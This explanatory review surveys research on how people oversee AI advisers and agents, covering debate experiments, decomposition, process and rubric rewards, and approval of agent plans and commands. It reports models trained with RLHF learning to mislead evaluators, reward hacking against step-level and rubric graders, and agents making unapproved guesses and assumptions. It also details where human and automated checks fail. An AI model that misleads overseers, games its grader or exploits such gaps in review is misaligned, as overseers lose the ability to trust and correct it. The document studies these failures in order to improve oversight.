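Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people and stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and each person judged only one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a session with a single persuader, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

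The 16-point rise overstates the evidence for debate. There were two possible answers, so if everyone in the debate group had guessed at random after the debate, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. Judging by the percentages, the group had 92 people, and that many people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. The main results also don't include a direct test of debate against the single persuader.

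Combining several people's judgements after a debate, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further. Among people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone. In the forecasts of research results that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied, however, confident people were less accurate. Confidence may be a better guide to accuracy when people have just heard both sides, but the two tasks differed in many other ways.

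Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate, so a firm can't assume that an AI judge would benefit as people did. Whether people benefit also depends on the format. When Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers two opposing explanations with no further exchange between them, the fact-checkers didn't overrely on the AI, but they didn't become more accurate either. They may have ignored both explanations.

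### When the adviser is usually right

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people answered hard questions better when they chatted with a language model than either they or the model did alone. This looked like evidence that people could spot the model's mistakes, but in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found another possible explanation in the transcripts.

On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

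To see how well this strategy can work, suppose each question has two options, and a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the others, scoring 70% alone. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model only when they don't know, they score 40% + (60% × 75%) = 85%, which is more than the model scores, without finding any flaws in its arguments. The advantage disappears once the questions are too hard for the person to know any of the answers. Like the judge in Christiano's game, the person is relying on a source with a good record.

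The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, about long stories that people had no time to read in full. Prior knowledge couldn't have produced the earlier gains on that task.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, that most participants couldn't answer themselves. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to GPT-3.5. People who used the model were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model's 75% on its own. Others who also read AI-written arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not detectably different from the model alone.

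The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

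After doing their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Poor guidance probably contributed. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

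But some of the extra confidence was reasonable. If the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 40% of its errors without ever casting doubt on a right answer, then a person who finds no error should be 83% confident in the answer (0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6)). If research exposes only 10% of errors, they should be just 77% confident. A supervisor who finds no flaw in a plan should therefore consider how likely their check was to find one if there was one.

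Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which such a method had helped people judge better than they would if a leading model only gave them its best answer. DeepMind's fact-checking study is arguably an exception, because people did better with quoted evidence than with the AI's verdict and confidence score. Recchia and colleagues used simple tools in both of their experiments, and a longer debate might have worked better.

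### Persuasion without truth

Training that rewards models for convincing people can make their explanations more misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without becoming better at the tasks.

The researchers also trained models on whether their answers were correct. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, this training did not reward the model for better explanations. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A supervisor who judges plans by the quality of their explanations could accept a bad plan that is explained well or reject a good plan that is explained poorly.

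Current models are also very persuasive without special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy through text chat. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

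Much of the advantage seems to have come from how much the AI could write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. A supervisor might therefore limit how much an adviser can write, as Kenton and colleagues limited their critic. But a short explanation may leave out something important, and neither study tested whether a limit improves people's judgement.

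These experiments measured how far people's attitudes moved, not whether people became more accurate, and the AI had no opponent. Debate is meant to protect a supervisor from a persuasive adviser by adding an equally persuasive critic, but this works only if the side arguing for the truth has an advantage.

### From known answers to future plans

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so one debater had to defend a claim that someone could prove wrong. But in a debate about whether a product launch will succeed, both sides might tell the truth. If the launch has a 60% chance of success, one debater can list good reasons to expect success and the other can list good reasons to expect failure. A supervisor who only picks a winner doesn't learn how likely each outcome is, which is what they most need to know.

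The results should carry over best to the facts a plan depends on. For example, a critic can point out that the supplier has never filled an order this large, and the supervisor can check this before approving the launch. No one can check in advance how a rival will respond. A debate might bring up responses the supervisor hadn't considered, but the supervisor would still need a forecast to know how much weight to give each one.

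The closest evidence on plans is a set of questions in Shi and colleagues' study that asked people whether plans for AI agents were safe. People correctly identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the tool that listed three answers and 84.9% with the other tool. With the tools, they also accepted more of the safe plans. But they only had to recognise a danger in a written plan, which is easier than predicting sales two years ahead.

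Many plans also raise questions of value, which have no known correct answers to check against. In a summary of DeepMind's work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people must remain the source of information about what people value. One reader objected that people's answers change depending on how the question is framed or what they have recently read. If so, a debater could win by framing the choice well, even if every factual claim in the debate was true.

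Researchers could test debate on real plans without waiting years for the outcomes. They could give new reviewers the 43 research ideas carried out in Si and colleagues' study, some with a debate and some without, and compare the ratings with the known results. They would have to use debaters that hadn't learned those results in training.

### Premortems and devil's advocates

A team runs a premortem before anyone knows how its plan will turn out. In this method, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the team imagines that the plan has already failed. Each member privately writes down reasons for the failure, and the team uses them to improve the plan. Because everyone has to explain the failure, nobody seems disloyal for raising a problem.

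The idea draws on an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), *Back to the future*. They studied "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. People produced more reasons when they treated the event as certain, while whether it lay in the past or the future mattered much less. In a 2007 article, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That overstates the result, because the experiment measured the reasons people gave and not whether those reasons were correct.

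Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on 178 people who were assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing the plan's pros and cons. Since people usually expect too much of plans, lower confidence will often be more accurate. But if the premortem lowered confidence in every plan equally, it would not change how people rank them.

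An AI system can also play devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested this with groups making decisions with AI advice. A language model challenged the AI's recommendation in some groups and the majority's opinion in others. The researchers found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on the AI.

The order in which a supervisor uses these tools may also matter. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, though they didn't test this. A supervisor could write a premortem before reading the adviser's case for the launch, then ask a second model to add to the premortem. If one of the imagined failures is that most customers return the product, the supervisor can ask for a small trial and check the return rate before approving the full launch.

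## Can a large decision be split into parts that a person can check?

A supervisor who can't judge a launch plan as a whole may still be able to judge a supplier's quote or the wording of a safety rule in it. Decomposition means splitting a decision into smaller questions, answering them separately and combining the answers. It works if the parts are easier to check than the whole, and if checking all the parts is enough to check the decision.

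### A product launch in four questions

Suppose an AI adviser recommends launching a kitchen appliance. The supervisor might split the decision like this:

| Question | Best evidence before the launch | What the AI can show the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| How many will people buy? | Pre-orders or a small trial | Sales of similar products |
| What will each one cost? | A signed quote | The quote, with its conditions |
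| Is it legal to sell? | Safety tests and a lawyer's opinion | The text of the rules and the certificates |
| How will rivals respond? | Their past behaviour | Records of earlier price cuts |

The AI can answer most of the cost and legal questions with a document that the supervisor can read. For questions about demand and rivals, it can cite past cases, but its answers are still forecasts.

The supervisor then has to combine the answers. Suppose the launch has fixed costs of £400,000 and the firm makes £50 on each unit. It expects to sell 12,000 units if its main rival does nothing and 6,000 if the rival cuts its price, and the chance of a price cut is 40%. Expected sales are (0.6 × 12,000) + (0.4 × 6,000) = 9,600 units, which bring in £480,000. A 5% chance of a £1 million recall costs £50,000 on average, so the expected profit is £30,000. If the chance of a price cut is 60% instead of 40%,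 the firm expects to lose £30,000.

The decision therefore depends on the question with the weakest evidence. The supervisor would learn little from spending another hour on the supplier's quote, and should spend that hour studying the rival instead. The legal question is different because no sales forecast can make up for a product that is illegal to sell.

### How errors combine

Some conclusions hold only if every step is right. If a conclusion needs ten independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 60% of the time (0.95 to the power 10). For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

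EleutherAI, a research group, measured this effect in GPT-3, an early language model. When GPT-3 worked through arithmetic problems step by step, its accuracy was 66% on problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. It scored 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered in one go. Splitting the problems helped at every level, even though the errors accumulated.

Checking each step can make a plan much more likely to be right. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of being right, the whole plan has about a 60% chance. If a reviewer finds four-fifths of the mistakes and someone corrects them, each step's chance rises to 99% and the plan's to 90%. But if the reviewer also objects to 10% of correct steps, 65% of flawless ten-step plans will receive at least one objection, so the supervisor should investigate the disputed step before rejecting the plan.

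These calculations assume that mistakes are independent. Three reviewers who each miss a fifth of mistakes will all miss a given mistake 0.8% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they all miss the same ones. In the launch, the forecasts of demand and of the rival's response might both rely on a report that overstates the size of the market by half. A supervisor who checked each forecast against its source would approve both.

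### Ought's experiments with people

Ought had spent several years testing decomposition before it argued for supervising process in a 2022 post. Ought (2018) described factored cognition as splitting the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces for workers "who don't know the big picture". The workers are deliberately given little context because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes and train an AI to imitate them, which they can't do for ten years of work.

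*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an early trial in which 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on 40 mathematical programming problems in late 2018. Each programmer inherited the notes and code of the person before, and together they solved four of the problems. In the longest chain of turns, a one-line bug went unfixed through 41 people's turns because nobody could understand the code and find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled making the most progress when the last person had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The trial is weak evidence of how well experienced teams could do, because most participants were new to the method and only 25 problems had more than five turns.

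Ought (2020) then split up the checking instead of the work. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, along with supporting subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never the full review, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method passed 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for a catch rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and judges disagreed widely about the same steps. With another reasonable pass mark, 40% of the claims that passed were false. The experiment also didn't show whether two levels of argument worked better than one, which matters because the method is supposed to scale to much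 deeper arguments.

Ought proposed using larger arguments and training judges better, but hadn't tested either. A reader later commented on Evans's online forum post announcing the results, asking what had happened to the project and what that implied for the approach.

Ought had more success with Elicit, its AI research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer runs a chain of language-model steps on questions about papers where the answers are known, finds the step that fails, and improves it or splits it further. To identify the placebo used in a medical trial, for example, the program might first find the relevant section and then read the answer from it. If it confuses two experiments in the same paper, the developer can add a step that lists the experiments first. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for identifying placebos, from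 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing papers.

The developer always had the correct answers and could use them to find the faulty step. A supervisor has no correct answer for a new launch, though a firm could use its past launches to improve its procedure. Reppert and colleagues also predicted that, without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance.

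### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Mathematics allows a clean comparison between feedback on reasoning and feedback on answers, because a person can check each step and a computer can check the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on primary-school problems. Some models imitated full solutions written by people, while others learned only from whether their final answers were right. The two groups had similar rates of wrong answers, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% of the first group's contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 19.8% of the second group's. For example, one solution included the claim that there are two days in a day but still gave the correct number of face masks.

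Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often than with the final results it was trained on (85% compared with 77%). Training with this kind of reward model reduced reasoning mistakes to 5.5%. The researchers warn that these results may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the result, as when an adviser manipulates a customer into reporting satisfaction.

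*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the labels. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were right, so ten steps at 95% would score 0.60. Out of many solutions to each problem, the one it scored highest was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

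Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. They didn't train the solver to get higher scores from it, which would have rewarded the solver for exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### Why reasoning training turned to checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason almost entirely from final answers. The first version wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded correct answers and the right format. No one scored the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

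DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they judged steps or answers, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them also took a lot of computing power. DeepSeek had tried step-level rewards early on but gave them up because, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct.

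*Stop Summation* (2025) gives an example of step-level reward hacking. One way of calculating the reward penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into a single step, which left no separate steps to check. To counter this, the researchers added rewards for verifiable answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking because they are based on known answers.

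Researchers still use step-level feedback where a reliable checker exists. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to check written proofs, using step labels based on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Other methods label a step by how often continuing from it leads to the right answer. These methods still rely on outcome feedback, so they share the weakness of the roll-outs that brought back reward hacking in the MONA loan experiment.

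Nobody can look up the right answer for a launch, so DeepSeek's success doesn't help a supervisor judge one. For general tasks such as writing, even DeepSeek used reward models based on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Rubrics for work with no answer key

For work of this kind, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular task. An AI grader decides whether the work meets each criterion, and the reward is

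R = Σwₖsₖ ÷ Σwₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A launch rubric might give 3 points for naming a supplier with enough capacity, 3 for subtracting returns from the sales forecast, 2 for citing the safety rules and 2 for discussing rivals. A plan that ignores returns but does everything else scores 0.7, even if returns would ruin the product.

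*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. A second model learned to write plans without seeing the criteria, while a frozen copy of it used the criteria to grade its plans. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the criteria and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals.

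That is good evidence that training improved how the plans looked to experts. It is weaker evidence that the grading was accurate, because AI judges agreed with the experts only 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Goel and colleagues accept that carrying out the plans would be the ideal test, but they didn't do it. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, human reviewers' ratings barely predicted the later results, so even a grader that matched experts perfectly might be a poor guide to which plans work.

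Graders do better when the criteria are explicit. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), an AI's scores for physics exams agreed with instructors' scores about as well as instructors agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for criteria that required interpretation or several pieces of reasoning at once. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that experts agreed with 90.3% of AI judges' evaluations of writing, but the experts saw the AI's scores and reasons before giving their own view, which makes agreement more likely.

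Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that AI judges often kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed either the answer or the criterion. A supervisor can test for this by changing "subtracts returns" to "ignores returns" in the launch rubric and seeing whether the score changes.

A rubric is more likely to fail when it is used to train a model than when it is only used to grade answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader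 made about seven times as many of these errors, but both graders made the same kinds in similar proportions, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. A supervisor who adds a second AI grader therefore shouldn't assume that its mistakes will be independent of the first one's.

A better grader also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model covered more points but became less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medical consultations, where coverage rose by 5 points and appropriateness fell by 28. All of these judges were AI models, so the studies don't show how doctors would have ranked the answers.

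Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random during training so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in AI-written rubrics before training starts. Neither approach guarantees that the rubric includes the most important criterion.

### Faults that lie in no single part

The main objection to decomposition is that every part of a plan can pass its own check even though the plan as a whole is bad. The supplier's quote might apply only to orders of 20,000 units, but the sales forecast is 12,000. The lawyer might have cleared the appliance for adults, while the forecast assumes that parents will buy it for their children. Someone working on the whole plan might notice either conflict, but a person who sees only the quote doesn't know that the number of units matters.

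In Ought's film experiment, some false claims could not be refuted with a short quote. One was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotes calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The full review made clear that they were older, but the evidence was spread across the text. When Ought examined nine false claims that had passed, it found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes, and a quote can't show that something is missing.

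Language models have a similar difficulty. According to Reppert and colleagues, Press and colleagues found in 2022 that models still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time when they had answered every sub-question correctly. Later prompting methods narrowed the gap.

One response is to check separately whether the parts fit together. Goel and colleagues' grader checks whether each part of a research plan is consistent with the rest. The launch has four parts, which form six pairs, so a supervisor could compare every pair and would find the conflict between the quote and the forecast. This is harder with ten parts, which form 45 pairs. Some faults also appear only when three parts are considered together, and ten parts form 120 groups of three.

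Ought proposed letting critics object in their own words, so that they could point out missing evidence. A critic who has read the whole plan could then tell the supervisor which two parts to compare. This would make the supervisor's task much easier, but only if the critic finds the conflict between them and has a reason to report it.

A person can score the whole decision as well as its parts. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose. They added an overall preference between answers to recover qualities missing from the rubric, and using both signals generally produced better answers than using either alone. For a launch, however, the overall preference would come from the same kind of unaided judgement that decomposition was meant to improve.

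A small trial avoids that problem because it tests the parts together. If the firm sells 500 appliances in one city, it will learn about demand, returns and faults without having to predict how they interact. It will learn less about the rival, which may not cut its price until the full launch.

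## Do people catch bad plans and actions when asked to approve them?

In most studies published so far, people miss more bad plans and actions than they catch. The studies are about AI agents, which carry out tasks using software such as a web browser or a payment service. Because an agent works in steps, it can ask a person to approve the whole plan or one action at a time before it proceeds. Other studies test how well people check finished work, when the agent may already have sent an email or spent money.

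### Approving a plan before the agent starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people with an AI assistant built on an older model, GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. It then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. About half the participants could edit the plan, and the rest could not. In both groups, some people could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, while for others it ran automatically. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

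The researchers rated three of the original plans as sound and three as flawed. Overall, participants' trust matched the plan's quality half the time. It matched in 75% to 97% of cases when the plan was sound, depending on the task and the group, but in only 3% to 27% when the plan was flawed.

This is what one would expect if people trusted almost every plan. The published figures imply that, among the 127 participants who couldn't edit, an average of 13% distrusted a flawed plan and 13% distrusted a sound one. A participant's distrust was therefore no evidence that a plan was flawed.

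The ratings were strict, however. The credit-card plan counted as flawed, yet the assistant got the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. A currency exchange is a better test because the original plan never worked. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained. Only about 16% of the people who couldn't edit the plan said they distrusted it.

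Letting people edit the plans gave mixed results. Of the 121 people who could, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes raised the currency plan's rating by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the assistant then completed that task just over a tenth of the time. But the changes made another flawed plan slightly worse and lowered the ratings of the three sound plans by 0.2 to 0.7 points. One sound plan, which set an alarm for every weekday and then moved Thursday's to the evening, succeeded 92% of the time when people left it alone and 79% when they could edit it. People who could edit also found the work more frustrating and were less confident in the plans.

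Participants earned a bonus of only 5p for each good plan or correct result, and the money in the tasks wasn't real. A manager reviewing a launch plan has more reason to be careful, but could still do the same kind of damage by editing the plan without knowing how the agent will turn each step into an action.

### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. When the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

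Neither figure measures how many errors people catch. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. People also reject plans that contain no error. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers described drafting plans with an agent over several rounds, questioning its choices and adding details it had missed. Rejecting a plan can be an ordinary part of that process. Users of Claude Code probably think harder about plans than about single commands, but this doesn't mean they catch more of the dangerous ones.

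In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the automated check alone.

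Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the approval fatigue described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers whose sessions ran past 50 requests may have worked differently from the start.

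Many users skip some or all of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed that nothing in the study could do harm. Finally, the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

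In the study by He and colleagues, reviewing actions one at a time clearly helped with only one of the six tasks, planning a trip to Japan. The assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Its plan for the task was sound, so nobody could have found this error by reviewing the plan. The assistant got the right result about 5% of the time when it ran automatically and 23% of the time when people could correct each action, so most people still ended up with the wrong trip.

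### Checking the work afterwards

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check work an agent has already done. Thirty-six participants each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a hidden fault that they missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run their own examples and question the agent.

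Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

When participants missed faults, it was rarely because they hadn't tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but they often chose the wrong checks. In 23 cases they did only general ones, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. One hidden fault made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

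Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So a supervisor who has used agents for years may be no better at checking a sales forecast than someone who has never used one, unless the supervisor also knows about sales.

People make similar mistakes with everyday tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent and could follow its work as well as check the result. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed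 it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also did most of their checking at the end. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was right, which would lead people to miss the hidden faults in the programming study. Some trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work, for example when it used a software library that was new to them. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, can't show how many errors the developers missed.

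### Does the agent do what the approved plan says?

Several of these developers judged an agent's work by its plan. One said, "I just look at the plan." This works only if the agent follows the plan and the plan settles everything that matters.

Recent agents do follow simple priorities in a plan. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (September 2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in what to look up first, such as a hotel's ratings or its prices. Across two models and three types of task, switching plans changed by 60 to 99 percentage points how often the agent looked up a particular item first.

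In one set of customer-service tasks, an agent looked up a certain item first 91% of the time when the plan put that item first, 85% of the time when it had no plan, and 0.3% of the time when the plan put the other item first. So watching an agent carry out one approved plan doesn't show whether it is following the plan or would have done the same thing anyway. A supervisor would learn more by changing the plan in a test run and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

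Following a plan didn't reliably improve results. Li and colleagues also had agents attempt 1,080 tasks from start to finish. Having a plan changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points, and the differences on customer-service tasks could all be due to chance. AI models wrote the plans, no supervisor approved them, and the measured steps only looked up information. The study therefore doesn't show whether an agent would keep to an approved plan when a step failed or when the next action could do harm.

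An assistant can also make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the assistant had a top-rated plan, and 235 (33%) still ended with the wrong result. In about half of these failures, the assistant chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a usable action at some step. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a supervisor who approves a plan to transfer money still hasn't checked details such as the account number.

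An agent makes some decisions only after the supervisor has approved its plan. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the ticket price after failing to find the real one, so nobody could have objected to the guess when approving the plan. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed.

People may not notice when an agent departs from their instructions, even with those instructions in front of them. Participants in the October 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues could open a full list of requirements at any time but still missed most of the hidden faults. The researchers planted those faults, so the study doesn't measure how often agents depart from their instructions on their own.

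A firm that approves a launch plan therefore also has to decide which choices the agent may make without asking. If the plan names a supplier that can't deliver and the agent picks another, nobody has approved that choice. Some users of the web-browsing agent wanted to see more clearly what had changed whenever it revised its plan. Showing the changes would let a supervisor judge the new supplier without rereading the rest of the plan.

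### Which changes to the review process help?

The studies measured how several changes affected the share of bad cases that people or automated checks caught. The tasks differed, so gains in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Change | Time of review | Caught without the change | Caught with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Automated check instead of a person (Anthropic) | Before an action | 13.6% | 89% |
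| List of requirements and assumptions instead of a flowchart (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) | After the run | 39% | 65% |
| Feedback on earlier tasks (Dissanayake and colleagues) | After the work | 28% | 51% |
| Full log and instructions instead of an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | Before an action | 45% | 67.5% |
| Early in a session instead of after 50 prompts (Anthropic) | Before an action | 5% | 17% |
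| Preview of the consequence instead of a log (Hossain and colleagues) | Before an action | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Requirements linked to evidence instead of a plain record (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) | After the run | 54% | 54% |

**Fewer prompts.** The testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so cutting the number of requests would not have been enough to make them reliable. Approval fatigue is still a good reason to ask people less often. Anthropic compared different stages of a session, so its results don't show whether people review better when an agent asks them less. Users who switch off permission requests get fewer prompts but also lose the check.

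None of these studies compares how often people catch bad plans with how often they catch bad actions on the same task. The developers' accounts suggest that plan review is useful for choosing an approach before the agent has done much work. But a plan can't reveal errors in details the agent hasn't filled in yet, such as an account number or an itinerary. For a product launch, a supervisor could approve the budget and supplier in the plan, then approve the payment separately once the agent has filled in the details.

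In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught the most wrong answers with a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an outline of sensible steps can hide that the agent carried one of them out badly. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to question difficulty. People also took almost nine minutes per question with the list, compared with about seven with the flowchart.

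The third study tested an improved version of the list, in which each requirement and assumption linked to the evidence for it. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the improved list and 73% with a plain record of the agent's work. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from two correct answers that people rejected with the plain record.

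When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the plain record. The new display may have contributed to the higher confidence by showing a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record, even if that record was wrong. A supervisor who sees a tick beside "returns subtracted" in a sales forecast should therefore know whether it is based on the sales data or on the agent's own record.

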